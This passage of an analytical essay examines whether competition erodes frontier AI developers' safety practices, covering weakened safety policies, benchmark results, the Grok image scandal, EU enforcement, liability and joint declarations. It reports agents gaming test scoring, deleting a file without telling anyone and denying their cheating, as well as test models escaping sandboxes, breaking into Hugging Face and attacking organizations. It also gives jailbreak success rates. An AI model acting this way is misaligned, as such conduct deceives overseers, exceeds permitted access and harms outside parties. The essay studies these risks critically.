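Four of the six policies with such language date from February 2025, the deadline by which many companies had promised, at a summit in Seoul, to publish a policy. A month earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had shown how close Chinese developers were, but the timing doesn't establish that it prompted the language. Anthropic had widened its own clause several months before DeepSeek-R1 came out.

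Some companies have also stretched or ignored the safety rules they kept in place. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases for the Midas Project, a group that monitors these policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as high-risk for hacking, without all the safeguards that outside readers thought its policy required. OpenAI said the policy's wording was ambiguous. xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one test, and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued the rule did not apply to coding models.

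A California law requires AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them. Anthropic wrote a separate, vaguer policy to comply with it, so its more detailed promises remain voluntary. Gallagher's examples come from a critic of the industry, and OpenAI and xAI disputed what their rules meant. But no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model went on sale.

### Do cheap or little-known models behave worse?

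A company can weaken its promises and still sell safer models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

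| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models means little. But the difference between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance.

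A low price does not reliably predict more cheating. OpenAI's Sol line costs a quarter as much per output token as Anthropic's Fable, yet GPT-6.2 Sol cheated no more often than Fable. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Moonshot's best model costs the same per output token as Sol. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% between versions 5 and 5.5, and the newer version cheated less than a third as often.

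A developer's fame doesn't predict a good result either. The two worst models came from Google, one of the richest companies in the world, and Elon Musk's xAI. Cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its cheaper line. Google's reputation evidently did not make the company equally careful with all its models. But Flash also belongs to an older generation, and newer models seem to cheat less, so the gap may reflect age as much as price.

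Cheating by an agent mainly hurts the customer who pays for the work, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it. Tests of safeguards against weapons are a better guide to whether companies protect outsiders. With a single attempt, Gray Swan's attackers got help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's main model, Sol, was almost as hard to misuse as its strongest, Astra. In a public contest in November, people sent models 5.7 million messages designed to break their safeguards. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model (0.3%), and most often against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

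Developers' safety rankings can reverse from one test to another. In July 2026 the UK's AISI published a study of how five OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved on hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI's three models each tried to cheat in 11% to 14% of 475 tests, and Anthropic's two in 8% to 9%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Gray Swan ranked the two developers in the opposite order, although it tested different models on different tasks. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of resistance to instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

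Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did badly in a September 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents running on it were also about 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow planted instructions. The US Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, published the results with a warning against relying on foreign AI, so it had an interest in the outcome, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. DeepSeek has released several models since.

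The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta's grade again suggests that money and fame aren't enough to ensure good safety practices. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control.

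These results fit the idea that entrants are less careful than early deployers, since OpenAI and Anthropic usually rank highest. But both have more experience, computing power and safety researchers than most rivals, so the results may reflect ability rather than willingness. The evidence comes from a handful of companies, too few to separate the effects of price, fame, nationality and age.

### What the Grok image scandal cost xAI

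xAI sold Grok, its chatbot, partly on having fewer restrictions than its rivals, and in 2025 gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting. Among similar products, a seller can stand out by being lax as well as by being careful.

In late December 2025, users of xAI's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children.

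xAI at first answered reporters with an automatic message that dismissed their stories as lies. On January 9, 2026, it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general followed on January 14, and at about the same time xAI said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26.

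Investors and users were much less concerned. On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced it had raised \$20 billion, \$5 billion more than its target. Downloads of the Grok app reportedly rose. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early February at a valuation of \$250 billion, higher than its reported valuation a month earlier, though Musk controlled both companies.

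On January 12 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks, and by late February xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use it in classified systems. In the same weeks the Pentagon threatened to end a contract with Anthropic worth up to \$200 million because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government, one of the most important customers for AI, thus penalized one developer for its restrictions while signing up another that had just failed badly on safety.

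In those first two months, the scandal cost xAI very little money. Fines may still follow, of up to 10% of worldwide revenue under British law and 6% under EU law. But such cases are slow. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches, two years after opening that investigation.

xAI did change its product within about three weeks, under pressure from officials who could block it or sue. The harm fell on outsiders, and some customers wanted the very feature that caused it, so a rival with stricter rules could not win those customers by being more careful.

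### Models held back from sale

Some developers have given up sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

OpenAI did something similar in 2019, before there was much of a market. It initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Outsiders built a copy within six months, and OpenAI released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

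Withholding a model is less useful when rivals are close behind. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, withholding one gives defenders about half a year. A developer that spends that time helping them repair software achieves more than one that just waits.

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed their company could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

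This suggests that caution has survived a year of intense competition, at least among the staff. Axios reported that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but a company could also benefit from withholding models, by using them to do research faster than its rivals. Models can also be dangerous before they are sold, as Anthropic acknowledged. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been taking part in an internal security test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's scoring system.

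Holding back a model can also save money or avoid trouble with officials. The strongest models take a great deal of computing power to run. After the US government's order against Fable, a developer might also delay a release because it feared another order more than an accident. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

### Competition, stronger models and politics

The price war can't have caused Anthropic and OpenAI to weaken their safety promises, because they did so before the large price cuts began in July 2026. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, OpenAI added its own in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. The race to build the best model is a more plausible cause, especially since Anthropic itself cited competition.

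Rising capability probably mattered as well. A promise to pause at a dangerous threshold is easy to make while the threshold is far away and harder to keep as models approach it, so even a company without rivals might have reconsidered. Competition still seems to have made a difference, because Anthropic says in its appendix that it would delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead, though nobody has yet been able to test that promise.

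Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in when models crossed its thresholds, but over the same period American policy shifted towards economic growth and competition with China. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules, since its own argument implies that nothing else will work.

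OpenAI made the deepest price cuts in the summer of 2026, and in December its models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. This is evidence against the idea that thin margins quickly make companies careless, but five months is a short time, and the company's total sales were probably still growing. A developer under financial pressure might first cut work that has no immediate effect on test scores, such as research on controlling much stronger models. Developers don't regularly publish how much staff time and computing power they devote to that research, so outsiders could miss such a cut for years.

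## Where frontier AI differs, and what could keep its developers cautious

The table below compares frontier AI with other industries on five features that affected whether firms in those industries stayed careful. Open-weight models have their own row because their developers lose control of them on release.

| Product | Can buyers see how safe it is? | Can victims trace harm to the seller? | Can the seller recall it? | Does a minimum standard bind entrants? | Can the worst harm exceed what the firm is worth? |
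|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Partly, if the firm publishes its mileage | Yes | Yes, often with new software | Yes | Unlikely while rich parent companies own them |
| Airlines | Hardly | Yes | Yes, by grounding planes | Yes, before the first flight | Yes for small airlines, without insurance |
| Generic medicines | No | Rarely | Yes, except for pills already taken | Yes, but inspections vary | Yes for small makers |
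| Consumer devices | Not before they fail | Often not, if the maker is obscure | Only if owners respond | For some products | Yes for small sellers |
| Frontier AI sold as a service | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | For some entrants | Yes, even for the largest firms |
| Open-weight frontier AI | Partly | Rarely | No | Mostly on paper | Yes |

A bank can test a model on its own customers' questions before it signs a contract, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help a stranger attack a power station. Public tests such as Gray Swan's provide some of this information, though developers' rankings change from one test to another. Researchers can study open-weight models more closely than closed ones, but their results may no longer apply once somebody retrains the model.

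Harm is easiest to trace when it happens in a conversation on the developer's own computers, because the developer has a record of it. Makers of open-weight models have no such record. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, warned that anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. It cites breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Knowing which model was used doesn't reveal who the attacker is, and a free download leaves no sales record.

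A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it from every customer almost at once, which no carmaker can do with a car. Nobody can withdraw open weights, and even a user willing to stop using them may need time to replace the model. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

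The EU sets a minimum standard for any developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model there. The United States has no equivalent federal standard, and California's fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million, so a careless newcomer can avoid them until its revenue passes that threshold.

The worst harm could cost more than any developer is worth. Dean Ball gives the example of a \$5 trillion cyberattack that uses a model from a company worth \$800 billion. A small company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model would be able to pay for almost none of the damage.

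### Harm before any sale

Some risks arise inside the company before customers can buy the model. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Developers also increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones. Customers have no influence at this stage because they haven't bought the model and may not know it exists.

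In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including Sol, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to escape a test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the test, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organizations.

Tests in other industries can hurt outsiders too, as the death of Elaine Herzberg showed. But California can revoke a permit to test driverless cars, and a company needs the FDA's clearance before it tries a new drug on volunteers. AI companies generally need no outside approval for internal tests. A price war might make the problem worse, because if selling access to a model brings in little, a company may gain more by keeping its best model to speed up its own research.

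### Minimum standards

A minimum standard reduces what a firm can save by being careless, so it becomes more useful as margins shrink. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of biological attacks, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. For Anthropic, with annualized revenue above \$65 billion in August, the maximum would be about \$2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which, judging by Cruise's experience, could cost much more than a fine.

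The first test of these powers began in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's breaches, but the AI Office found them insufficient and formally requested more. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests went to leading developers around the world. The questions included whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

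Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the breaches, because both happened during testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on sale or into use. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for reading the research exemption narrowly. On his reading, the Act applies once a company uses a model internally for other purposes, but it arguably doesn't cover testing before that point.

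That reading seems to favor the companies, but it may not protect OpenAI, which began selling Sol the same summer. The Commission could also argue that developers of models covered by the Act must assess risks throughout development, so a breach during a test is evidence that they assessed those risks poorly. Bloomberg's sources suggested something similar.

The AI Office may have too few people to oversee a crowded market. The FAA could not keep up with even one airline, ValuJet, and the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people. The office has also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

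Open-weight models make enforcement even harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The House committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a leading model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. That is far below a third of any plausible training cost. The person who makes the model dangerous therefore takes on none of the developer's duties, and the original developer may have done everything the Act required before publishing it.

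### Liability and insurance

Families have begun to sue chatbot makers. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. Other parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Settlements don't establish how much care the law requires.

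If a court decides that question, a developer may not be able to defend itself by pointing to careless rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court held that the owner should have installed one because it cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for leaving out a cheap safeguard that none of its rivals uses. That conflicts with the company policies that let developers lower their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones.

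Insurers could add pressure by charging careless companies more, as they did with airlines, but many are excluding AI instead. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. In August there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, a small number for a country with millions of businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Most insurers' policies don't mention AI at all, which may leave claims in dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

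These exclusions affect the businesses that use AI more than they affect its developers. A travel agency that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose a careful model, which strengthens the pressure Tsoy describes. But if insurers won't cover the risk, the agency can't use their prices to judge which model is safer, and if it goes bankrupt, its victims may get nothing.

American law has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a similar cap to AI companies that have a federal body certify their safety practices. This would appeal mainly to companies with more to lose than the cap. A firm worth \$25 million already has a cap in practice, because it can go bankrupt.

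With open-weight models, there may be nobody worth suing. A developer may have published the model for free, a stranger removed its safeguards, and an unknown attacker run it on rented computers. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should be responsible for misuse they failed to guard against, as nuclear operators are if poor security lets somebody else cause an accident. Applied strictly, this rule might stop American developers from publishing their strongest models, but American courts would find it hard to enforce against a developer in China.

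### Making safety visible

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

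Evaluators inside a company can look for problems that customers never see, such as a cut to safety research or a model that misbehaves during internal use. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let these evaluators in, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners, so an AI company that wanted to hide a decline in safety could keep evaluators out.

The arrangement would also be hard to extend to a crowded market. At six evaluators per company, forty developers would need 240 evaluators. Buyers could use the reports to compare companies only if the evaluators ran similar tests at every company and published each company's score, which the FDA did not do in its pilot ratings of drug factories.

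Reports of near misses could reveal a decline in safety before a disaster does. The EU and California both require developers to report serious incidents, and California allows 15 days in most cases. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that European officials learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". In October the EU's panel of AI experts held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission.

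Incident counts can mislead in the same way as drug recalls. If customers punish the companies that report the most incidents, honest companies lose business to careless ones.

Makers of open-weight models can't report incidents they never see. One of the House investigation's 12 recommendations is an AI "bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If it works like the component lists that software companies keep, it would show which models a product contains. Businesses could then find out which of their products rely on a model with a known fault, though criminals wouldn't disclose the models they use.

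### Gatekeepers

Cloud platforms, app stores and governments could refuse models that fail safety tests, much as retailers refused uncertified hoverboards. App stores have seldom done this with AI. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their stores because of the sexualized images, but the companies did not remove the apps. DeepSeek's app disappeared from both stores in Italy in January 2025 after the country's privacy regulator questioned the company, but Italians could still download the model itself.

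Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud platforms, sell AI models of their own and have invested billions in Anthropic or OpenAI. If they set safety tests, they would be judging their rivals. They also compete with smaller companies that host the same open-weight models, so a platform that insisted on tests could lose customers to one that did not.

The House committees' November 2026 report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their investigation also showed how easily free models can get past a company's purchasing controls. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least \$5,000 to run. According to IANS, neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer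 or had paid one, so a purchasing department would have had no seller to question.

The proposed ban sorts models by country of origin, which is only a rough guide to safety. DeepSeek's models did very badly in the US government's tests, but so did a model from the American company xAI in Gray Swan's tests. The committees also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw after release either. And the government doesn't always reward careful suppliers, as its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed.

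### Joint commitments

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The text was still open to new signatories.

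The developers promised to disclose known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The last promise addresses dangers that arise before a sale, which customers can't influence. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no common limit on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

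The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers are missing from both published lists. The declaration therefore does not include Google and xAI, which made the two models that cheated most in Gray Swan's test, or the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models.

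A promise to shut down models "within their control" can't cover weights that people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards but promise nothing specific about it. Some signatories, including Mistral, publish open-weight models.

After a White House meeting in September, American AI executives signed a separate accord to police themselves. It was only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Voluntary promises tend to attract companies that already mean to keep them, and in a price war those companies bear costs that other sellers avoid.

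### The objection that rules protect incumbents

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules are "for the benefit of the incumbent". Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, argues that each large company's view of AI safety follows its financial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had invested in closed models, favored controlled systems, while Meta wanted cheap AI for its own apps and favored open ones.

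This objection has some force. Documentation and testing can cost a company with a hundred customers nearly as much as one with a hundred million. Restrictions on open-weight models would also weaken the competitors that have done much to push prices down, which would help preserve the premiums OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

But a company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. Opponents of regulation, including Harrison, whose venture capital firm invests in startups, have interests too. Rules can also spare small companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties generally apply to models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, so a startup that builds an app on another company's model avoids them. In Shapiro's model, a stricter standard makes entry cheaper. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation rules helped innovation in aircraft software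 by making legal risks more predictable. Aviation is an awkward example, though, because two companies build most of the world's large airliners.

The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models. Self-certification, which American carmakers use, makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, but it works because a carmaker can recall a faulty car. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so any check has to come before publication, when a small developer may have no revenue to pay for it.

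Governments could reduce that cost by testing the strongest open-weight models before release. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have both tested such models, so the skills exist. But a developer in a country outside the scheme could release a model without this testing, and people everywhere could download it the same day.
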